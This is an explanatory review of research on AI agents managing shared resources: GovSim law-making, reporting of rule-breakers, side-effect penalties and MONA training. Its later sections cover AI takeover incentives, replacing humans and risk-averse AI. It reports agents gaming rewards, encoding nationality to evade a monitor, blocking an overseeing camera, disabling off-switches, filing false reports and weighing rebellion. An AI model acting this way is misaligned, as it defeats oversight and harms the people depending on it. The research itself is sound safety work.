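Groups might do better if they could make binding rules. Rehm let five GovSim fishers propose laws as short computer programs. A law that won a majority vote took effect automatically and stayed in force. Each fisher needed 7 tons of fish a month, or 35 for the whole group, and dropped out for good if its catch and savings fell short. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

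On a normal lake, which can yield 50 tons a month, 52.5% of groups without laws and 75% of groups with laws lasted the year with nobody starving. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The most common proposals were catch limits, about a third of which passed.

Laws made almost no difference when the lake shrank until it could yield only 28 tons. No group without laws got through the year without someone starving, and only 2.5% of groups with laws did. Twenty-eight tons is enough for four fishers, so a group without savings had to lose a member. The agents often proposed expulsions, but most of these bills would have removed two or more members at once, and they almost never passed.

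Rehm had agents vote on versions of the same expulsion law, and the votes depended heavily on what the ballot showed. Agents approved the law 8% of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so they hadn't overlooked it.

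Letting the agents reason at length raised the survival rate on the shrinking lake from 2.5% to 27.5%, and led them to propose and pass more expulsions. Giving the group a treasury of 100 tons at the start instead raised the rate by the same amount. The groups with a treasury mostly shared it out, and all five members lasted the year in ten of the 40 runs. Giving one agent the power to pass laws on its own raised the rate only to 15%, which was not a significant improvement.

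### Reporting rule-breakers

Agents can also turn enforcement against their rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another in simulations of a fishery, a contest between chatbots and a social-media market. Half of the agents in each group were bad actors. Ye and Steinhardt had fine-tuned some of these on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, and prompted others to win at all costs.

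At first, any report removed its target from the simulation. In the market and the chatbot contest, the fine-tuned bad actors filed many false reports, since removing any competitor helped them. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, because removing a heavy harvester left more fish for everyone else. But the agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most of the fishers had been removed within three rounds.

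A more robust system gave each agent a reliability score. With v confirmed reports and f false ones, the score is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how heavily false reports count. Every agent starts at 0.67. If k is 3, an agent with three confirmed and three false reports falls to 0.21. It would still have 0.56 if true and false reports counted equally. A small language model investigates an accused agent only when its accusers' scores add up to at least 0.67, and the system removes the agent only if the model finds a violation.

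Ye and Steinhardt compared this system with four others by how well each removed rule-breakers without removing other agents. It came first or second in 11 of 12 settings, including all four in the fishery. It uses growing penalties like those Ostrom found in long-lasting human communities, but applies them to false accusers. The comparison didn't measure how many fish were left, so it doesn't show how much the stock benefits from better reporting.

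### The strongest models

The best evidence on more capable models comes from *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which includes an apple-harvesting game. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents kept the orchard productive for much longer than the other models, and their notes show they had worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow. They also earned the most and shared the apples fairly evenly. The other models did little better than a simple greedy strategy. But the apples ran out in every trial, including those with Opus 5.5.

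No one seems to have published results from shared-resource tests of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. Opus 5.5's lead is a reason to expect some improvement from them. But GPT-5 preserved Borah's pool in every run with a boss and in none with a king, so a good result in one setting wouldn't show that a model spares resources in general.

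## Can a penalty make an agent count damage that its reward ignores?

Patience alone doesn't give a factory owner a reason to spare a lake that the factory never uses. Designers can give an agent such a reason by adding a penalty, as they did for the office robot's flat battery. But they have to foresee each kind of damage to penalize it, and a robot in a real building could damage thousands of things. Researchers have therefore looked for general side-effect penalties, which lower an agent's reward for changes that its task didn't require, so that designers don't have to list everything to protect.

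This is difficult because almost every task requires some changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare an agent that breaks a vase on the shortest path across a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Neither can undo the damage, but only the first could have done its job without it. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out both. They instead use

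total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

The penalty uses d to measure how far the current state of the world departs from a baseline state, and β sets the penalty's weight. A suitable β makes the penalty for breaking the vase larger than the benefit of the shorter walk, while leaving the omelette worth making. Choosing d and the baseline is harder, because a poor choice of either can give the agent new reasons to do harm.

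### How much an action puts out of reach

A simple choice for d is how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state the world could be in. The reachability of state y from state x, R(x; y), is γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. It is 0 if the agent can't get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

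d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Suppose a lake can only be full, low or dead. In one step, the agent can fish a full lake down to low, let a low lake refill, or kill the lake from either state. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are as follows.

| Starting from | Full | Low | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lake | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Low lake | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
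| Dead lake | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the baseline is a full lake, a low lake reduces the reachability of one of the three states by 0.1, so d is 0.03. A dead lake reduces the reachability of one state by 1 and another by 0.9, so d is 0.63. The agent's penalty is about 19 times as large for killing the lake as for lowering it.

Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares where an agent learns by trial and error. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it aside, where the agent can still move it. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either route, because it ends up on the other side of the box. The agent with the simpler penalty therefore took the short route every time, while the agent with the relative reachability penalty took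 the longer one.

### Compared with what?

The starting state is the obvious baseline, but a penalty measured from it also counts changes the agent did not cause. In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to its goal. Eating the sushi cannot be undone, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. On a shared lake, the same baseline would give an agent a reason to stop other people from fishing.

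The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But in the vase test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an unbroken vase counts as a side effect. The agent therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back to avoid the penalty.

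Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with the result of doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized only once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. The table shows the results for relative reachability with each baseline in the tests by Krakovna and colleagues.

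| Baseline | World used for comparison | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | As it was when the agent began | Takes the sushi | Passes |
| Inaction | As if the agent had never acted | Passes | Puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | As if the agent had skipped its latest action | Passes | Passes |

(A version without discounting, which ignores any change the agent can reverse, also passed the vase test with the inaction baseline.)

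The stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks a few steps later. By then it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the penalty doesn't count the break. To count delayed damage, the penalty has to compare forecasts of what would happen if the agent did nothing more, with and without its latest action.

Even with a perfect forecast, a penalty may not make an agent prevent damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that opens a door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the forecast assumes that it will do nothing afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. They therefore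 recommend the inaction baseline after all, since the vase stays intact if the agent never leaves the house.

Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both undo an earlier action. We want the agent to close the door, because the draught was an accident, but not to put the vase back, because saving it was the goal. A penalty that only compares states of the world can't distinguish the two, so the designers would have to specify which effects they wanted.

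Doing nothing may not be a sensible baseline either. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would crash the car. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats would incur no penalty. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but somebody would have to define an equivalent for every task.

### Keeping other goals within reach

The method in *Conservative Agency*, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. The idea is that breaking expensive equipment would interfere with many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could get by taking action a in state s and then pursuing only that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing,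 the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose the agent could get 10, 5 and 5 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing, and 10, 2 and 6 after a certain action. The sizes of the changes add up to 4, and the do-nothing values add up to 20. With λ = 0.67, the default in these experiments, the penalty for the action is 0.67 × 4/20 ≈ 0.13.

AUP also penalizes gains in ability, because an agent about to be switched off can do better on nearly every goal by disabling the switch. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on gains can also discourage useful improvements.

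Turner and colleagues compared several versions in five gridworlds. To pass all five, an agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet from reaching a person. The relative reachability agent in these tests used the inaction baseline.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
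|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The last version used a perfect model of its world to forecast several steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because comparing single steps misses most of a delayed effect.

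Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. If goals were unrelated, the designers would probably have had to generate a huge number before one protected the crate. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that actions harming one goal tend to harm many others.

The weight λ has a practical upper limit of 1 in these tests, because above that the agent never finishes its task. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, but it also ends the run. The agent then can't pursue any other goal, so it incurs a penalty of λ, for a net of 1 − λ.

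### Tasks the agent may get next

Krakovna and colleagues later gave a simpler reason to avoid side effects. Somebody may want the agent to do another task in the same place, and an agent that breaks the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Their method rewards the agent for how quickly it could complete a randomly chosen future task, starting from the world as the current task leaves it, including any damage.

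This gives the agent a selfish reason to care about the state it leaves behind, like that of a sole owner who will fish the same lake next year. It also addresses the gap in training coding agents on separate tasks, where an agent never has to extend its own code. A designer could in principle reward such an agent for how easy it would be to add a random next feature to its code, though estimating that would be hard.

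A reward for future tasks also gives the agent a reason to take the sushi, because some future task might involve it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore capped the reward at what it would have been if the agent had done nothing so far. If the agent needs n steps to complete a future task, and would have needed m under inaction, it gets the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ, so it can't gain by making the task easier. In worlds without randomness, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

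The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per run after training. In the coin tests, the agent has to collect coins, which disappear for good once collected. It can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them.

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase in the way | Box | Coins, 2 boxes | Coins, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
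| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory in the largest test, a puzzle with only three boxes and three coins. The neural network could handle it, but the agent still misplaced about one box per run.

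### A larger test

Gridworlds like these have at most a few thousand states, and often only dozens. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a test with billions of states. It is based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid and earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells. It can also wreck green patterns that have nothing to do with its task, sometimes just by walking near them, and the damage can spread.

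Computing reachability between all pairs of states is infeasible there. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used AUP with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each observation into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward, so nobody had to specify that green cells mattered. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same learning method, PPO, without a penalty. Side effects are the difference between the final green patterns and what they would have been without the agent.

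| Task | Side effects, % of unpenalized agent's | Reward compared with unpenalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | 28 | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63 | Lower |
| Create cells, others appear at random | 39 | 11% higher |
| Remove cells, easy | About 75 | About the same |

A penalty that seemed unrelated to the task therefore prevented much of the damage, usually without reducing the reward. A cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from its initial state, kept side effects low where nothing moved by itself. But the agent earned less reward with this penalty, and on the task with randomly appearing cells it usually wandered about and earned nothing.

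These results are from 2020, and the agents were tested on the same maps they had trained on. The penalty also didn't prevent damage during training, a separate problem that methods such as asking a mentor are meant to solve. As Turner and colleagues raised λ, the weight on the penalty, the agents became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

### Counting what other people lose

All these methods measure what the agent itself could still do, which isn't always what matters to other people. A robot that can climb stairs loses little by storing everything upstairs, but a wheelchair user in the same house might lose a great deal. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward an agent for the future returns of those who use the place after it. When its task ends, the agent receives

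α₁ × its own reward + γα₂ × the others' expected future return.

The designers choose the "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂. They can also use the return of whoever would be worst off, or count only losses compared with the starting state, so that the agent gains nothing by doing favours.

In one test, an agent with no concern for later users makes a salad in a shared kitchen and leaves the fridge open, which ruins the remaining ingredients. The considerate agent closes the fridge. An agent that imagines doing the next cook's task itself also closes it, because it has the same abilities as the next cook. When their abilities differed, considering the actual next user sometimes prevented harm that the other method missed.

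In the preprint of *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) used a crafting game to measure how much reward an agent gives up by being considerate to another. Two agents each need the only key to a workshop. Each loses a point per step, and the second can't finish if the first leaves with the key.

| Weight on the second agent's reward (α₂) | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
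| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 point and saves the second 90, so a weight of just over 1/90 is enough. With a weight above 1, the first agent lets the second go first, losing 8 points to save the second 8. Too much concern can make things worse overall. In another example, an agent that cares ten times as much about a gardener as about itself gives up 50 points to build a fence, and a third agent then has to take a longer route.

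The weight α₂ plays a similar role to the weight on other agents' apples in Commons Harvest, where all the agents were learning at once. Here the other agents behave in fixed ways, so the learning agent can treat them as part of its environment. It still needs to know what they value and how to compare one agent's gains with another's, and Alamdari and colleagues leave both problems open. The agent may also put off finishing its task to avoid the penalty for the harm it has done. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same approach for agents that affect people with differing values.

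Concern for others can also conflict with a side-effect penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In the basic version, a vat with a person inside stands on the agent's shortest path.

| Agent's reward | Vats left intact | People freed |
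|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1% | 99% |
| Task and side-effect penalty | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Task, penalty and concern for others | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The first agent freed people by accident, because it smashed whatever was in its way. The penalty stopped the agent from breaking the vat, which left the person trapped. With both terms, the agent smashed the vat to free the person but walked around an empty vat. The penalty alone discouraged even a beneficial change, because it measured change against doing nothing.

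### Penalties for language-model agents

Language-model agents can also do lasting damage, for example by deleting files or sending messages, but researchers have mostly tested for such harm after training instead of training agents to avoid it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives the example of ToolEmu, which replaces an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so testers can observe risky actions without real consequences.

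In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents with penalties. Unlike AUP, their method relies on rules that people write in advance, such as "read a file before changing it". A program checks every action against the rules and penalizes each action that breaks one. The agents also get a reward for completing the task, a smaller credit for following a rule, and a few demonstrations of correct behaviour. In simulated system administration and customer service, agents trained only on results broke the rules in nearly every run. Agents trained with the penalties broke no rules in nearly all runs and still completed most tasks.

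Li and Shi also let a small model, Qwen3-4B, run real commands in a protected computer environment. They penalized destructive commands, such as deleting whole directories.

| Per run, average of five training runs | Result reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12% | 10% |
| Harmful actions | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions | About 4 | About 13 |

The penalized agent did less harm while doing more useful work, so it hadn't simply become passive. But the model was too weak to complete many tasks with either reward. The result doesn't show whether a capable agent would give up an effective shortcut to avoid the penalty.

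Without a reward for results, a penalty can stop an agent from doing anything. In another experiment, a larger model was trained to prove theorems with only a penalty for invalid steps. Its success rate fell to nearly zero in all three training runs. The easiest way to avoid mistakes was not to try, which Li and Shi call the "inaction trap". Adding a credit for progress fixed this in one run of three. The SafeLife agents that stopped moving did have a reward for their task, but the penalty was heavy enough to outweigh it.

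Poorly chosen rules had the same effect in a simulated airline's customer service. A general rule to confirm before acting led the agent to avoid the risky actions that many customers needed. Rules based on the airline's own policies didn't cause this collapse, but agents trained with them did no better than agents trained on results alone. Replacing the rules with the model's own judgment also worked badly. In one comparison, a fixed rule cut violations to 0.38 per run, while a model judging itself left them at 0.94 and completed no tasks, apparently because about 6% of the violations it flagged were false.

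The right weight is also hard to find, as it was with λ in AUP. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and raise or lower λ according to how often harm occurs. Heavier penalties alone may not be enough. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studied models as they searched for loopholes in simulated rules, and varied the points they lost for outcomes such as an account suspension, up to 20 times the usual amount. Heavier penalties narrowed or slowed the search, but the models still optimized for the same gains.

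### A penalty on the lake

The GovSim lake is simple enough to show exactly what a penalty can add to self-interest. Suppose an agent with γ = 0 has the lake to itself. The designers subtract

λ × (next month's stock if it hadn't fished − next month's stock after its catch).

This is a stepwise inaction baseline that counts only losses.

| Stock (tons) | Catch (tons) | Next month's stock (tons) | Next month's stock without fishing (tons) | Loss that counts (tons) |
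|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 80 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 80 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

With the stock at 80 tons, the agent could catch 40 tons every month without shrinking it, but doing so incurs a penalty because the lake would otherwise have refilled. The penalty is right in this case, because a patient owner would also take only 30 tons at first, so as to catch 50 a month from then on.

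Each ton caught after the stock falls to 50 tons leaves two fewer tons next month. A penalty with λ above one half therefore makes the agent leave 50 tons, just as a discount factor above one half does for a sole owner. The agent still places no value on next month's fish themselves, but the penalty makes it behave as if it did.

In the slower lake, where the fish population grows by at most 20% a year, λ replaces γ in the marginal-growth rule. Starting from a full lake, the impatient agent leaves 22 tons if λ is 0.9 and 50 tons if λ is 1. It takes everything if λ is below 0.83 and nothing if λ is above 1.25. The designers have to set λ within a fairly narrow range, and they need to know how fast the fish population grows to find that range.

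A more general penalty wouldn't necessarily protect the catch. Undiscounted relative reachability counts only permanent losses, and a lake with 5 tons of fish left can still refill. An impatient agent would therefore avoid killing the lake, but it could take 95 tons from a full one without any penalty.

Whether the neighbouring lake is protected also depends on what the penalty measures. Poisoning that lake doesn't reduce the stock of fish in this one, so the penalty above doesn't count it. AUP or relative reachability could count the poisoning, but only if the agent's representation of the world includes the other lake and whether its water is clean.

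A penalty can also make an agent count losses that would otherwise fall on others. Suppose five fishers share a full lake and the other four take 10 tons each. If the fifth takes an eleventh ton, next month's stock falls by two tons. Under an equal split, a self-interested agent would count only its own share of that loss, 0.4 tons, but the penalty covers both tons. With λ above one half, even an agent with γ = 0 stops at 10 tons.

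This works less well if the others are greedy. If they take 15 tons each, 40 tons remain, and every ton the agent takes means two fewer tons next month, so the penalized agent takes nothing while the others take 60 tons between them.

The penalty disappears if the other four agents would take everything, because the lake will then be empty next month whether or not the agent fishes. Five agents with identical penalties could all try to take everything, get 20 tons each, and destroy the lake without incurring any penalty. A reward for the others' future catches would fail in the same way, because one agent's restraint wouldn't give them any more fish next month.

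A penalty that compares the result with a month in which nobody fished would count the empty lake against the agents. But it wouldn't give any one of them a reason to stop, because each would get the same penalty whatever it did. The designers could instead calculate each agent's penalty as if the others had taken only 10 tons. An agent would then ask for 10 tons, but if the others ignored the rule, they would still empty the lake and share the 10 tons that agent gave up.

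## Would an AI's dependence on people give it reason to protect them?

People build the chips that today's AI systems run on, supply the electricity, and own and repair the servers. An AI that harmed people badly enough would damage its own support, much as a fisher who catches every fish in a lake has none to catch the next month. A far-sighted AI might protect people out of self-interest, even if its designers set no penalty for harming them. But this protection would last only until the AI had an easier way to get what people provide.

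### The case for trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that trade could make peace worth more than conflict. They start from a prisoner's dilemma between people and a capable AI with different goals. If one side attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. So each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

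One proposed remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and the deals continue until somebody attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

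That calculation ignores discounting. With a discount factor of γ per deal, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is more than 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. If the two sides make one deal a day, they must value a reward a year away at least 80% as much as the same reward today. Salib and Goldstein say their numbers are only illustrative, and more valuable deals would require less patience.

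Even with enough patience, mutual attack is an equilibrium in this game. Suppose a future of trade is worth 6,000 to each side. A side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, so trading is better only if the other side is more than 50% likely to trade too. Salib and Goldstein also note that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. If both sides could predict when the AI would stop needing people, each would have reason to attack well before then.

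Some historical evidence supports the hopeful view. Salib and Goldstein note that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. But human trading partners have rarely been able to replace each other with machines.

### Upkeep and replacement

An AI that was better than people at everything could still gain by trading with them. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should hire the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing time for something more valuable.

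*On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that comparative advantage shows who should do which task, but doesn't ensure that anyone earns enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts, but there are fewer of them than there used to be. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that the same is unlikely to happen to people, because they differ enough from AIs to specialize and will control the wealth that automation creates. It concedes that wages won't always rise. People would also lose control of that wealth if an AI successfully attacked them.

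Whether an AI gains by supporting people also depends on which resource it is short of. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI short of chips could compensate people with energy, which they need and it can spare. They write that an AI short of energy would instead compete with people for it, and would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and let people "starve in the dark".

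Suppose an AI spends 100 a month supporting the people who maintain its servers. Machines could do the same work for 40 a month but would cost 5,000 to build. The table shows the total discounted cost of each option.

| γ per month | Keeping people | Replacing them | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 5,800 | People |
| 0.98 | 5,000 | 7,000 | People |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 9,000 | Machines |
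| 0.999 | 100,000 | 45,000 | Machines |

The AI does better to replace people if γ is above 0.988. Patience favors replacement here because a patient AI gives more weight to the later savings. Likewise, a long horizon didn't stop a sole owner from selling off a slow-growing stock when another investment paid more. Progress in robotics would also make replacement more attractive. If the machines cost only 1,000 to build, even an AI with γ = 0.95 would switch. An AI that wasn't sure the machines would work might keep some people in reserve, but only enough to restart the work.

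### What dependence would preserve

Even while people are cheaper than machines, an AI's dependence on them gives it reason to protect only their useful work. An AI that needs a million technicians gains nothing from looking after anyone else, and gains from treating the technicians well only if that improves their work. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out that the existence of benefits to both parties from trade doesn't determine how they divide those benefits.

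People might also lose control of their lives to AIs that serve them. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that an AI that does what people intend can also change what they intend, leaving them with fewer real choices while they still feel in charge. In the paper's simulations, AI systems could drastically change people's goals even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations were simple, so they show that such a loss is possible but not how likely it is.

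Some people hope instead that an AI would value humanity for its own sake, as conservationists value nature. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect an AI to end up with strange desires of its own, which are unlikely to include preserving us. They give this reply in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

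They argue that even an AI with a humanlike wish to preserve nature might not be good for us, because people protect the parts of nature they like. Pandas get far more attention than giant earwigs. Many people might want to alter screwworm flies, whose larvae eat living animals, to cause less pain. An AI might similarly preserve humanity but remove traits it disliked, such as loneliness or a love of music.

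This is a good reason not to count on an AI's affection, but the argument from dependence assumes only that an AI pursues its own goals and can't achieve them as well without people. Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to addressing that argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of the supplement. They write that AIs might respect one another's property but not people's. Nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from a hen, so an AI that took people's property might still be a trustworthy partner for other AIs. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty, which people couldn't do.

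Some commenters on *Comparative advantage and AI*, a LessWrong post, argue that we don't trade with mosquitoes because we can't communicate with them, and that weakness is rarely what prevents trade. Others reply that we might exterminate mosquitoes even if we could trade with them. Language models can already communicate with people, so communication is a much smaller obstacle for them. But an AI might still exterminate people if trading with them were worth less to it than the land and energy they use.

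Having several AIs wouldn't necessarily help. If they all depended on the same people, each would bear only part of the loss from mistreating them, just as each user of a shared lake bears only part of the loss from damaging it. The AIs could solve this problem with binding agreements, but they could use similar agreements to divide up what people own.

### Why a long horizon also rewards gaining power

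Designers who want an AI to avoid damaging what it depends on have a reason to give it a long planning horizon. But the benefits of power also come later, so a long horizon gives the AI more reason to seek power.

Suppose five fishers follow the full-lake rule, taking 10 tons each a month, and one of them finds a way to drive the other four off the lake for good. From next month on, that fisher could catch 50 tons a month, 40 more than before. The rule is worth following only if γ is above 5/6, which makes the extra catches worth more than 200 tons today. Any fisher patient enough to follow the rule would therefore gain by driving the others away if doing so meant giving up less than 200 tons of fish today. As sole owner, that fisher would keep the lake full, but the other four would have no fish.

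A long horizon can also lead an agent to learn multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. In the multi-step kind, early actions set up a reward that the agent collects later, so a human checking each action separately may not notice anything wrong.

### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training agents with γ = 0. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Each action earns

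immediate reward + overseer's approval,

and later rewards don't affect what the agent learns about that action. The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later, so the agent can still learn to carry out long plans. But it has no incentive to set up a trick for later unless the first step itself looks good to the overseer.

Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same feedback for both. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

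In another test, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues created data in which nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but wrote that an English applicant with identical figures had "very little disposable income". The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its performance.

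The third test used a gridworld in which the agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera and then push in both boxes, while an agent that looked only one step ahead did not. If the overseer's approval was inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate approval, at some horizons the agent did the task well without learning to block the camera.

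The approval has to be based on a forecast of outcomes, not on the outcomes themselves. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how well a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. An overseer would probably not have approved a move that the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor in other ways. They also note that a model might keep pursuing reward hacks for reasons unrelated to this training.

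MONA keeps later consequences out of the agent's training by design, as an early reset does by accident. A fisher trained this way would empty the GovSim lake unless the overseer considered next month's fish when approving its actions. Such approval would work much like the side-effect penalty on the lake, so the overseer would also need to know how the fish regrow. Without such approval, shorter horizons could lead agents to drain shared resources, as the less patient users did in the energy-reserve calculations.

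### Limiting how much an AI wants

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, proposes a different safeguard, which is to train AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. The AI can still plan far ahead, but it has less to gain from seizing power. Its utility from wealth of w dollars would be roughly

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where α sets how quickly it loses interest in more. With α = 0.01, $100 is worth 0.63, $500 is worth 0.99, and the whole universe is worth just under 1.

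Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. Rebelling is then worth 0.5. If the AI thinks people are only 51% likely to pay it x dollars for cooperating, cooperating is worth 0.51 × u(x), which makes it the better choice if the payment is at least $394. At a 10% annual discount rate, people could pay that as a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand about 98% of the universe at the same odds.

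The table applies the formula to other odds.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 90% | 95% | $295 |
| 99% | 95% | No payment is enough |

The last row shows the proposal's main limit. An AI that is nearly certain to win will rebel whatever people offer. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore focuses on earlier, less powerful systems, which people could pay to reveal any hidden goals or to do safety research.

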